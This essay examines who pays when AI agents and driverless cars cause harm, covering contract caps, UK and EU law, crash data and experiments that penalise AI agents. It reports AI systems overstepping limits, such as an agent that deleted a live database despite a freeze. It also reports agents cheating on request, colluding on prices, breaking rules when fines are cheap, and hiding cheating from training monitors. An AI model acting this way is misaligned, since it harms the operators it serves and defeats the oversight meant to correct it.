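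Lemkin set the task, but Replit had built the agent and the environment where it could reach live data, so they shared the operator's role. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. "We'll refund him for the trouble", he wrote in a post quoted by NDTV. No court had ordered a refund, and Masad cited no rule that required one. The refund depended on his goodwill, unlike the staked deposits discussed later, some of which pay users automatically.

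A refund normally returns what the customer paid for the service, which may have little to do with the loss the failure caused. Lemkin got his data back, so his main loss was probably time. If a company had permanently lost its customer records, the same refund could have covered very little of the loss.

Masad also announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its tools for restoring data and add a planning-only mode for the agent. These changes protect every customer, and Replit made them without losing a lawsuit, which supports the view that reputation can make companies careful. But Lemkin had told the story to a large audience, and a customer without one might have waited longer for an answer.

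### Liability caps in AI contracts

A company that sells an AI application often has one contract with the developer of the underlying model and another with its own customer. Each contract can limit what the seller pays.

OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The cap remains in the January 2026 version, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks contract changes. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* set the same limit. Both companies also exclude liability for lost profits, and Anthropic also excludes lost data, so a customer who lost a database might struggle to recover even the capped amount.

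Suppose a customer pays $60,000 a year and an AI agent causes it a $10 million loss. The seller pays at most $60,000, or 0.6% of the loss, and the customer bears the other $9.94 million. In Shavell's model, a cap has the same effect as a lack of assets. With *c* for the cap, the seller minimises

*x + p(x) · min(c, h)*

even if it has billions in the bank. A precaution that lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to the two parties together but saves the seller only $600 in expected payments. Having a thousand such customers would multiply both figures by a thousand and leave the seller's share at 0.6%.

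The exceptions differ between the two companies.

| | OpenAI, May 2025 agreement | Anthropic, current terms |
|---|---|---|
| Gross negligence or wilful misconduct | No cap | No stated exception |
| Seller's duty to cover intellectual property claims against the customer | No cap | No cap |
| Customer's duty to cover outsiders' claims against the seller | No cap; includes claims about the customer's own applications | No cap; includes claims about the customer's data or prohibited uses |
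| Customer's unpaid bills | No cap | No stated exception |

OpenAI's exceptions were unchanged in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026). The 2025 agreement also excluded all liability for beta services, which customers use at their own risk.

The customer's duty to cover outsiders' claims matters most for third parties. Suppose an application company builds an agent on OpenAI's model, and the agent does $10 million of damage to a stranger. If the stranger sues the application company, that company can normally recover no more than a year's fees from OpenAI. If the stranger sues OpenAI, the application company has to reimburse OpenAI without limit. Either way, the contracts put the loss on the application company. But they do not bind the stranger, and OpenAI can collect only what the application company is able to pay. If that company were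 bankrupt, OpenAI would have to pay any judgment against itself from its own funds.

### The case for caps

A cap lets customers choose how much risk to carry, and they often know better than the seller what is at stake. Suppose the $10 million loss has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so a seller covering all of it would need to charge about $160,000 instead of $60,000. A second customer keeps good backups, so the same failure would cost it only $100,000, or $1,000 a year on average. That customer would much rather pay $60,000 and carry the risk itself.

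A seller that could not tell the two customers apart would have to charge both about $110,000. The careful customer would then pay an extra $50,000 a year for cover worth $1,000 to it, and would probably leave. Full compensation would also give the careless customer less reason to start keeping backups, which is moral hazard on the buyer's side.

If customers could see how safe each product was, liability caps would do little harm even to safety. A seller could take a precaution that saves a customer $100,000 and profit by raising its price by part of that amount. But Lemkin could hardly have known beforehand that the agent would ignore a freeze. Customers also have limited ability to shop around for better terms. ConductAtlas found clauses that limit or exclude liability on 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks. Large buyers may be able to negotiate, but small ones usually accept the standard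 terms.

Caps therefore make the most sense for losses that customers can limit themselves, for example by keeping backups. They are harder to defend for faults inside a model, which only the developer can find and fix.

### How English law assigns responsibility

Air Canada's argument, as Rivers understood it, would also fail in England under the reasoning of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement of July 2026, because an AI is not a legal person. The law firm Slaughter and May says a court would probably treat what a chatbot on a company's website tells customers as coming from the company. But it adds that, under the Statement, carelessness lies more in how people designed, tested and deployed the chatbot than in the wrong answer itself. A customer bringing Moffatt's claim in England might therefore have to find out what testing the airline had done.

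Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that companies are free to divide risk and limit liability by contract, although statutes restrict some unfair terms. A business customer in Lemkin's position would therefore be subject to any liability cap it had accepted.

Where there is no contract, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable in negligence for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of an application built for one narrow purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model is less exposed to claims over unforeseeable uses. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the Statement compares this developer to a knife manufacturer, which is not normally liable when a criminal stabs someone.

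The Statement distinguishes harm that an AI causes on its own from harm that a criminal causes by misusing it. It considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm from autonomous acts, unless such acts were unforeseeable. Each well-publicised accident makes that exception harder to use. After July 2025, a company selling coding agents could not easily claim that nobody expected one to delete a live database.

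Victims may lose part of their damages if they were also at fault. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the example of a user who fails to intervene "when errors first emerged". If carelessness by several companies combined to cause one harm, the victim may not have to prove that any one company's failure was decisive. Mishcon de Reya explains that showing a "material contribution" to the damage can be enough, which could help when a developer, an application company and an operator all blame each other.

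Vicarious liability would make an employer liable if an engineer carelessly gave an agent access to live data, but not for the agent's own mistake if every employee had been careful. If nobody was at fault, no contract applies and the AI is pure software, the Statement says "the risk of harm lies where it falls", meaning the victim bears the loss. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing whether product liability should cover software.

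### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has already made that change. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use online, as Pliauskaite (2024) notes in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, a day earlier than in the original text. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any business.

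The manufacturer is liable if the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the defect caused the damage. The victim does not have to prove carelessness. A company that makes a defective component is liable too, which probably includes the developer of a faulty AI model inside someone else's application. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Nobody can use a contract to cap what they owe the victim under these rules.

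Only individuals can claim, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. The directive covers:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally.

Victims can also recover financial losses that follow from this damage, such as the cost of restoring family photographs, but not a purely financial loss like Moffatt's.

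A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or broke safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology's complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

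A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. How courts apply this defence may matter a lot for AI models, because developers often cannot explain why their models behave as they do. But a company cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arrived in a later software update under its control.

The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue for negligence. Negligence claims can cover losses that the product liability rules do not. The directive would have made evidence easier to obtain and let courts presume causation in some cases, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. A committee of the European Parliament thought the proposal premature and unnecessary, and the Commission formally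 withdrew it in October 2025. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission gave the lack of a foreseeable agreement as its reason.

### Which victims remain uncompensated

| Victim | Claim under the EU product rules? | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Person injured by a defective AI product | Yes | Negligence |
| Consumer whose private files an agent destroys | Yes | Contract |
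| Passenger who overpays because of a chatbot | No | Misrepresentation |
| Business whose live database an agent deletes | No | Contract, up to any cap |
| Company that a stranger's agent breaks into | No | Negligence |

Businesses are likely to bear the largest uncompensated losses. A business customer bears any loss above the cap, though it had a chance to read the contract and buy insurance. A company in Hugging Face's position had no such chance, and it has to prove carelessness with evidence that the other side mostly holds. The withdrawn directive was meant to make carelessness easier to prove in such cases.

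Consumers with small losses often have a good claim that is not worth pursuing. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, access to a tribunal that charged C$125, and the patience to pursue the claim for over a year.

Even an injured person with a strong claim under the EU rules may find that the manufacturer is bankrupt. The directive allows member states to compensate victims in that situation through special schemes, preferably without taxpayers' money, but does not require them to set one up.

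## Driverless cars and who pays for a crash

Driverless cars can kill strangers, and insurers have handled claims against them for years. AI agents that work inside computer systems have no comparable record. Different parties can bear the cost of a crash. Alphabet's Waymo runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel and takes responsibility for their crashes. Tesla sells cars with driver assistance and has held the human driver responsible. In Britain, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim first, then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

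### Waymo's insurance claims

Waymo develops the driving software, operates the cars and chooses the streets they drive on. Someone hurt by one of its cars in the United States must still prove carelessness or a defect, but does not have to divide the blame between a driver and a carmaker.

In 2024 Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. Waymo (2024) reported nine claims for property damage and two for injury over 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Swiss Re built the human comparison from more than 500,000 claims and over 200 billion miles of driving. Waymo had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims, so human drivers would have had roughly 75 property claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Newer cars could explain part of that gap, but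 the reductions were still 86% and 90% against recent human-driven models with driver assistance, according to Jang (2026) in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*.

The study found only two injury claims, both still open when it came out, but luck is unlikely to explain so low a count. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, 25 claims would be expected, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be far below one in a million.

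Liability claims are a better measure of the costs a company imposes on others than crash counts, which include accidents that someone else caused. Jang puts Waymo's reported crashes at about 5.4 per million miles, compared with about 0.43 liability claims per million miles in the Swiss Re study.

The newer figures, however, are counts of crashes. Waymo publishes its own. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, provides an outside check in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers examined 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and kept the ones that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police, about 22%. Of the crashes they kept, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

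| | Swiss Re and Waymo | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2024 | July 2026 | Data to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | 25.3 million | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| What they counted | Liability claims | Crashes worth reporting to the police | Crashes with a reported injury |
| Compared with human drivers | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |

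The city results are harder to reconcile. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was only 35% below the human rate in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix. But in Waymo's injury figures, San Francisco shows the largest improvement of any city, at 90%. The two sets of figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo's cars look safer than human drivers on either measure, but the choice of measure would matter a lot to an insurer setting a price for San Francisco.

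### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes, but the driver has to stay alert and ready to take over. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

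Tesla had usually defended such cases by blaming the driver. That defense worked in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, where the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Benavides was the first of these cases with a third-party victim. Benavides Leon and Angulo had never agreed to monitor Autopilot.

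On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Singleton Schreiber. Electrek (2026) reports that the jury awarded $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss. The $43 million is Tesla's share of the loss, so the whole loss came to about $130 million and the share of the driver, McGee, to about $87 million, which few drivers could cover with their own money or insurance.

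The driver may be unable to pay for the harm, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem again, and has no say in how Autopilot checks that drivers are paying attention. Tesla could pay and could change the design. But a driver who looks away is also at fault, and a rule that put all the liability on Tesla would give drivers less reason to watch the road.

Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. Leaving aside legal fees and the possibility of a smaller award, refusing made financial sense only if Tesla thought the chance of a $243 million verdict was below about 25%. It may also have worried that settling would attract more claims.

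Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and on 9 July several outside groups filed briefs supporting the company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), joined by a trade association of insurers, objects to holding carmakers liable for leaving out safety features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That reasoning is weak because a company can behave recklessly and still be the smaller cause of an accident.

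The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), citing Electrek. That cut would leave Tesla owing about $172 million. No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can refile it, according to Electrek.

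### Britain's insurer-pays-first rule

Britain's rule spares the victim an argument like the one in Miami. It comes from section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. The legal scholar Goudkamp explains that Part 1 of the Act, which includes this section, has been in force in England, Wales and Scotland since 21 April 2021.

1. It applies when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place. The government keeps a list of the vehicles that count.
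2. If the vehicle is insured, the insurer is liable to anyone who suffers damage, including the insured person. The victim does not have to prove that anybody was careless or that the car was defective.
3. If the vehicle is uninsured because it belongs to a public body that the law excuses from buying insurance, the owner is liable instead.
4. Damage means death, injury and damage to property, but not to the vehicle itself. There is a limit on property claims, matching the limit on compulsory motor insurance.
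5. A victim who was partly to blame receives less.
6. The insurer cannot use the policy to escape liability, with one main exception. It may refuse the insured person's own claim if they made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety.
7. Everyone else who was liable for the accident remains liable, and section 5 lets the insurer recover from them what it has paid.

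Suppose a car driving itself injures a cyclist who was 20% to blame and whose losses come to £200,000. The car's insurer pays £160,000. If a fault in the car caused the crash, the insurer can then claim that money from the manufacturer. Since British product liability law covers a car's software, the insurer does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

This arrangement separates compensating the victim from deterring the manufacturer. The victim is paid early by an insurer that can afford it. The manufacturer bears the loss only if the insurer recovers the money from it, or if insurers charge so much to cover unsafe cars that people stop buying them. An insurer is far better placed than the victim to sue a carmaker, since it has lawyers and may see the same fault in many claims, but it needs to know what the car did. Herbert Smith Freehills criticised the 2018 Act for not specifying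 who must record a vehicle's data or who may see it, whereas Germany requires a "black box" that records whether the human or the system was in control.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces the list with a system of authorisation, under safety principles that must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised vehicle will have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives and must be in good financial standing. The person in the driver's seat will be immune from prosecution for most driving offences that arise while the car is driving itself. A service with nobody in that seat, such as a robotaxi, will need a licensed operator. The Act also allows the government to require companies to record and share data. The 2018 insurance rule stays in place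 and will apply to authorised vehicles.

In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. The government appears to have put no vehicle on the 2018 list before Parliament voted to replace it, so there are few or no claims to show how the rule works in practice.

### Did liability make Waymo's cars safer?

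Waymo is liable for its crashes and has few claims against it, as the economic argument predicts. But its record would be the same if liability had made no difference. Waymo's cars carry more kinds of sensor than Tesla's and keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz notes. Tesla's customers use Autopilot wherever it will switch on. A Waymo car also has no human driver to take over, so the company could hardly have launched the service without very reliable software, whoever had to pay for crashes.

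A company may also accept responsibility for its software because it already trusts the software and so has little to lose. Companies with weaker software have good reason to keep a human driver in the seat and legally responsible.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, complicates the claim that liability explains Waymo's safety record. Like Waymo, Cruise ran its own fleet and was liable for its crashes, yet California suspended its permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The two companies' crash rates can't be compared because, according to IIHS, only Waymo published its driverless mileage.

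A better test would compare the same cars under different rules about who pays. If a manufacturer sold the same model in Britain and in a country where victims have to sue, researchers could compare how quickly it fixed faults in each. The comparison would still be difficult, because the manufacturer would probably send the same software update to both countries.

### What makes a robotaxi's risk possible to price

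To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often losses happen and how much they cost. At 0.43 claims per million miles, and assuming an average claim of $30,000, Waymo's expected claims come to about 1.3 cents a mile. The insurer adds its expenses and a margin for error. The premium goes up if crashes become more common, so Waymo has a reason to take care even if no victim wins a large verdict.

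Three things make that calculation possible. Minor crashes are frequent, so an insurer can spot a problem before many people die. Vehicles also record what happened. In a fatal Texas crash, for example, investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Finally, insurers know how often human drivers crash, so they have a starting point for pricing a new kind of driver.

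The use of driverless cars can be measured in miles, so incidents can be compared with how much the cars are driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives a small example in which the number of recorded self-driving incidents rose very slightly from month to month while incidents per million miles fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, so the example is weak evidence about safety, but it does show that a count of incidents alone can be misleading.

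Even with all this, the data are thinner than they look. When a city has too little experience to be reliable by itself, actuaries blend its own crash rate with the average for all cities:

*estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate*

The weight given to a city's own record, *Z*, runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the city accumulates miles. Jang calculated it for Waymo from 648 crashes between June 2025 and April 2026. Even with nearly 47 million miles in that period, Phoenix had a *Z* of only 0.455. Its own rate was 2.90 crashes per million miles and the average was 5.59, so its estimated rate was 4.37. Austin, with about 7 million miles, had a *Z* of 0.115.

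Crash rates are harder to predict in a city where Waymo has never driven. Jang's forecast for Boston ranged from 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles, and for Miami from 0.05 to 11.3. The middle estimates, around one crash per million miles, are lower than the rate in any existing city. They look too low, because Jang's formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version, which multiplied the rate about sixfold for the version in general use. But the wide ranges still show an insurer how uncertain the risk is. Software updates also make the risk hard to predict, since each one can change it overnight and make older crashes a poor guide.

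An AI agent working in computer systems shares the problem of updates and lacks most of the advantages.

| | Robotaxi | AI agent in computer systems |
|---|---|---|
| Small losses | Frequent, and companies must report many of them | Probably frequent, but mostly unreported |
| Measure of use | Miles | No agreed unit; hours, actions and permissions all matter |
| Records | Sensor data and federal crash reports | Detailed logs, usually in the operator's hands |
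| Human baseline | Hundreds of billions of miles | Unknown for most tasks |
| Size of one loss | Usually limited to the people and property nearby | Can spread across many companies |

The records are the easiest of these problems to fix, because software can log everything an agent does. It is harder to know whether small failures predict large ones. A car that often brakes late will probably hit something eventually, but it is much less clear whether an agent that buys eggs without permission is likely to break into another company's servers.

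Rare, large losses also make it hard for an insurer to reward care. The operator in the earlier example had an agent with a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, or 0.5% with a safety check. If an insurer covered a hundred such agents, which failed independently, it would have a 13% chance of a year without losses if no operators ran the check, and a 61% chance if all of them did. A year without losses would therefore be only weak evidence that operators were being careful. With ten thousand agents, the insurer would expect 200 losses without the check and 50 with it, and could easily tell the difference. Until it covers that many, it has to inspect the safety checks directly or charge careful and careless operators much the same.

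## Whether a penalty can work on the AI itself

Lawsuits, fines and insurance premiums affect an AI agent through the people behind it, who may be hard to identify, short of money or protected by a contract. Penalising the agent directly would avoid those problems if the threat of a penalty changes what agents do. It usually changes what human delegates do, but they also refuse some orders without that threat, and an operator who replaces them with software loses that restraint.

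### How delegating to a machine affects honesty

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people who could earn money by having a person or a machine cheat for them. In the main task, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting a six every time earned 60.

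The first study had 597 participants. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to leave the reporting to a simple computer program.

| Who reported, and how the participant instructed the program | Participants | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 152 | about 95% |
| The program, told which number to report for each roll | 142 | about 75% |
| The program, trained on one of three sets of examples | 150 | about 50% |
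| The program, given a goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 153 | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same. The last figure is based on a somewhat strict standard, because anyone who set the dial even one notch away from full accuracy counted as a cheat. But the pattern also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported.

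People cheated more when they did not have to spell out the lie. An operator who tells an AI agent to maximise profit is in much the same position. If the agent then breaks the law, the operator can truthfully say that nobody told it to, which is a useful defence under a statute that requires knowledge, such as California's hacking law.

In another study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for AI models and human delegates, and recruited 975 people to act as the delegates. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants asked for no more cheating from machines than from people. Human delegates carried out roughly 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though obeying earned them more money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98%, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%.

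The researchers repeated the comparison with a task in which people declared their earnings and paid 35% of them to the Red Cross. When asked to declare nothing, human delegates obeyed 26% of the time and AI models 61%. But the humans were no more likely to be fully honest, as both groups declared the full amount 35% of the time. The remaining humans mostly hid part of the money.

The stakes were tiny and the models are now old, so these obedience rates are weak evidence about current systems. An explicit ban at the end of the user's message also made all four models mostly honest in the die-roll task, though general reminders about fairness had little effect on the three newer ones. But somebody has to write that ban, whereas a human delegate's reluctance needs no instruction and cannot be removed by the person giving the orders.

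### Telling a model about a fine

Fines are one possible substitute for that reluctance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company. A state regulation called for purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800 and offered better quality and faster delivery.

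When the prompt said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the prompt also said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. It fell by less for five other models and did not change for the remaining five. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance returned to 100%. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so the smaller drops may be due to chance.

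Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late because they treated the fine as a price. Arithmetic also explains much of the result. Breaking the rule saved $2,400, so a $2,400 fine would only cancel the saving even if an audit were certain. A $7,200 fine makes obeying cheaper once the chance of an audit exceeds one in three.

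The company would pay this fine, and the agent would lose nothing. The experiment therefore supports making operators liable, since it shows that a penalty on the company can change what its agent does if the penalty is large enough and the agent knows about it. But the effect is easy to undo. In a version with softer wording and the small fine, compliance fell to 9% or less in every model when the user mentioned an urgent deadline. Even an instruction to obey the law whatever the user said fully restored compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash.

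### Taking simulated money away

Unlike those tests, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) involved collecting fines, though only from simulated profits. It used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by an AI model, made the same two products and could avoid competing by dividing the market so that each dominated one product. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed ones.

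The researchers compared three sets of rules over 90 runs each. Under the first, firms simply tried to make money. The second added a written ban on collusion to the prompt. Under the third, a program watched the market for signs of collusion and responded with a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and, as a last resort, a suspension. Firms that went back to competing could earn relief.

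| | No ban | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Sanctions lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written ban had little effect overall, and with two copies of GPT-5 Mini the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

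The design requires the chance of a sanction multiplied by its cost to be at least as large as the gain from colluding. If dividing the market adds $500 to a firm's profit and the program catches it half the time, the sanction has to cost at least $1,000.

It is less clear that the fines themselves reduced collusion. Unlike firms under the written ban, firms facing sanctions also received a notice every round that listed what the program was monitoring, their current status and how to recover. The program also monitored two of the measures that the researchers used to score collusion, so a firm could improve its score by avoiding whatever triggered the program. Total profits fell by about 16%, but the fines probably account for part of that, so customers may have gained less than the scores suggest. The program imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run, so many firms offended again after paying.

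*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of a financial penalty from that of a warning. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for competing firms. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the firms' profits brought prices close to that level, even with the prompt that had produced the highest prices. Adding a third seller that set random prices worked better still, so it may be easier to change the market than to punish the firms in it.

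Written instructions had different effects in other pricing experiments. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents built on DeepSeek-R1 colluded even when told not to. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), telling the agents to avoid collusion lowered prices. The effect of fines may well vary in the same way, so a regulator could not assume that a fine tested on one agent would work on another.

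Outside markets, the evidence is worse for penalties. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) covers a game in which players choose how much to put into a shared pot. When human players could pay to punish one another, contributions in the final round were about 12 tokens higher. Among AI models, contributions were between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens lower, partly because the models tended to punish the players who had given the most.

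*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested punishment in a simulated town where ten agents, all running on a Grok model, could steal, hit each other or burn down buildings. Victims and witnesses could report crimes, and a proven report led to a sanction. The sanctioned agent committed another crime after 18 of 21 sanctions when the only proof was a witness's word, and after 31 of 36 when the proof came from a signed log of every action. The next crime typically came one hour of game time after the sanction.

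Nearly all of those sanctions fell on one agent, Anchor, whose instructions told it to "manufacture productive conflict". In an earlier round of the experiment, the other nine agents together committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with witness reports and 9 with the signed log. There were only five runs of each kind and their results varied a lot, but these numbers suggest the threat of sanctions may have restrained ordinary agents while having no effect on Anchor. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also built the software they were testing, which blocks crimes in advance, so they had an interest in showing that punishment falls short.

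### Why a simulated fine is not a loss

A person who pays a $1,000 fine has $1,000 less to spend on other things they want. In these experiments, a fine is a number in the text that the model reads before its next move. The fine matters because the model was prompted to make money. If researchers give the model a different goal, as they did with Anchor, the same fine may have no effect. The fine also doesn't carry over to the next run, when a new copy of the model starts with a full account.

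To have something to lose, an AI agent would need to have aims that last beyond one task, hold money or other resources that help it achieve them, and be unable to escape a loss by starting again under a new name. None of the experiments tests whether a model meets these conditions.

Deterrence needs only a change in behaviour, whatever produces it, so if telling a purchasing agent about fines makes it obey the law, the operator should tell it. But this is a precaution the operator can skip, like any other, and an operator who expects to pay for little of the harm has little reason to take it. Penalties of this kind therefore depend on the operator's liability and cannot replace it.

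### Penalties during training

A penalty can have a lasting effect during training, when a developer adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. But the model may learn to avoid detection. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) works out when that happens.

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for appearing to complete a task that is in fact impossible. Cheating costs it 0.05 in effort, and hiding the cheating costs another 0.10. A monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating. With these made-up numbers, the average payoffs are:

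| | No penalty | No reward if caught | No reward for any cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheat openly | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Cheat and hide it | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.15 |

Training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Without a penalty, that is open cheating. If the developer withholds the reward only when the monitor catches the model, hidden cheating earns the most, and the monitor would have to catch more than 85% of it before giving up earned more. As the model switches from open to hidden cheating, the share of attempts that the monitor flags falls from 90% to 30%, which looks like an improvement to the developer even though the model still cheats every time. If cheating never earns the reward, for example because the developer has fixed the flaw it exploits, giving up earns the most.

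However, the same penalty can make the model honest on tasks it can probably solve, because honest work can then earn more than hidden cheating. Hochberg also describes an experiment in which developers penalised a model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After long training, the first model still cheated but no longer revealed its intentions in its reasoning.

Impossible tasks were part of the background to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI has since started rewarding models for correctly reporting that a task is broken. In Hochberg's model, this can work if an honest report earns more reward than hidden cheating and the developer checks enough reports to discourage false ones.

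A court cannot retrain a model itself. It could order the developer to do so, but the developer would have to carry out the retraining and know whether it had worked.

### Proposals to give AI systems money to lose

Some lawyers and researchers propose letting AI systems own property, so that courts have something to take. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. The other options it listed included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The Commission did not propose such a status, and in October 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

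Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), propose letting some AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue. They have in mind a system capable enough to threaten people, with aims that differ from theirs. Its owners may switch it off or retrain it at any time. Without these rights, it cannot own anything or hold anyone to a promise, so it gains little by cooperating and loses little by attacking first. People can work this out too, which gives them a reason to act first. With these rights, each side could profit from years of trade, and both would lose that income by fighting. An AI system with property would also have something that a court could take away.

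The argument assumes an AI system with lasting goals that money can help it achieve, which the agents in the experiments were not shown to have. Acting on it would also give resources to a system that may use them against people. Salib and Goldstein are writing about future systems, and their argument may well hold for those. It applies much less to a coding agent that deletes a database by mistake.

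In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) accepts that nobody can fine or imprison today's agents "in any meaningful way". Xu proposes that agents hold their own digital wallets and build a public record of their work that they could pledge as collateral. An agent that defaulted would damage its record and lose business. But agents would issue their own identities, so one with a bad record could return under a new name. The pledge would restrain an agent only if its good record was worth more than what it could gain by cheating.

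### Would legal personality protect the owners?

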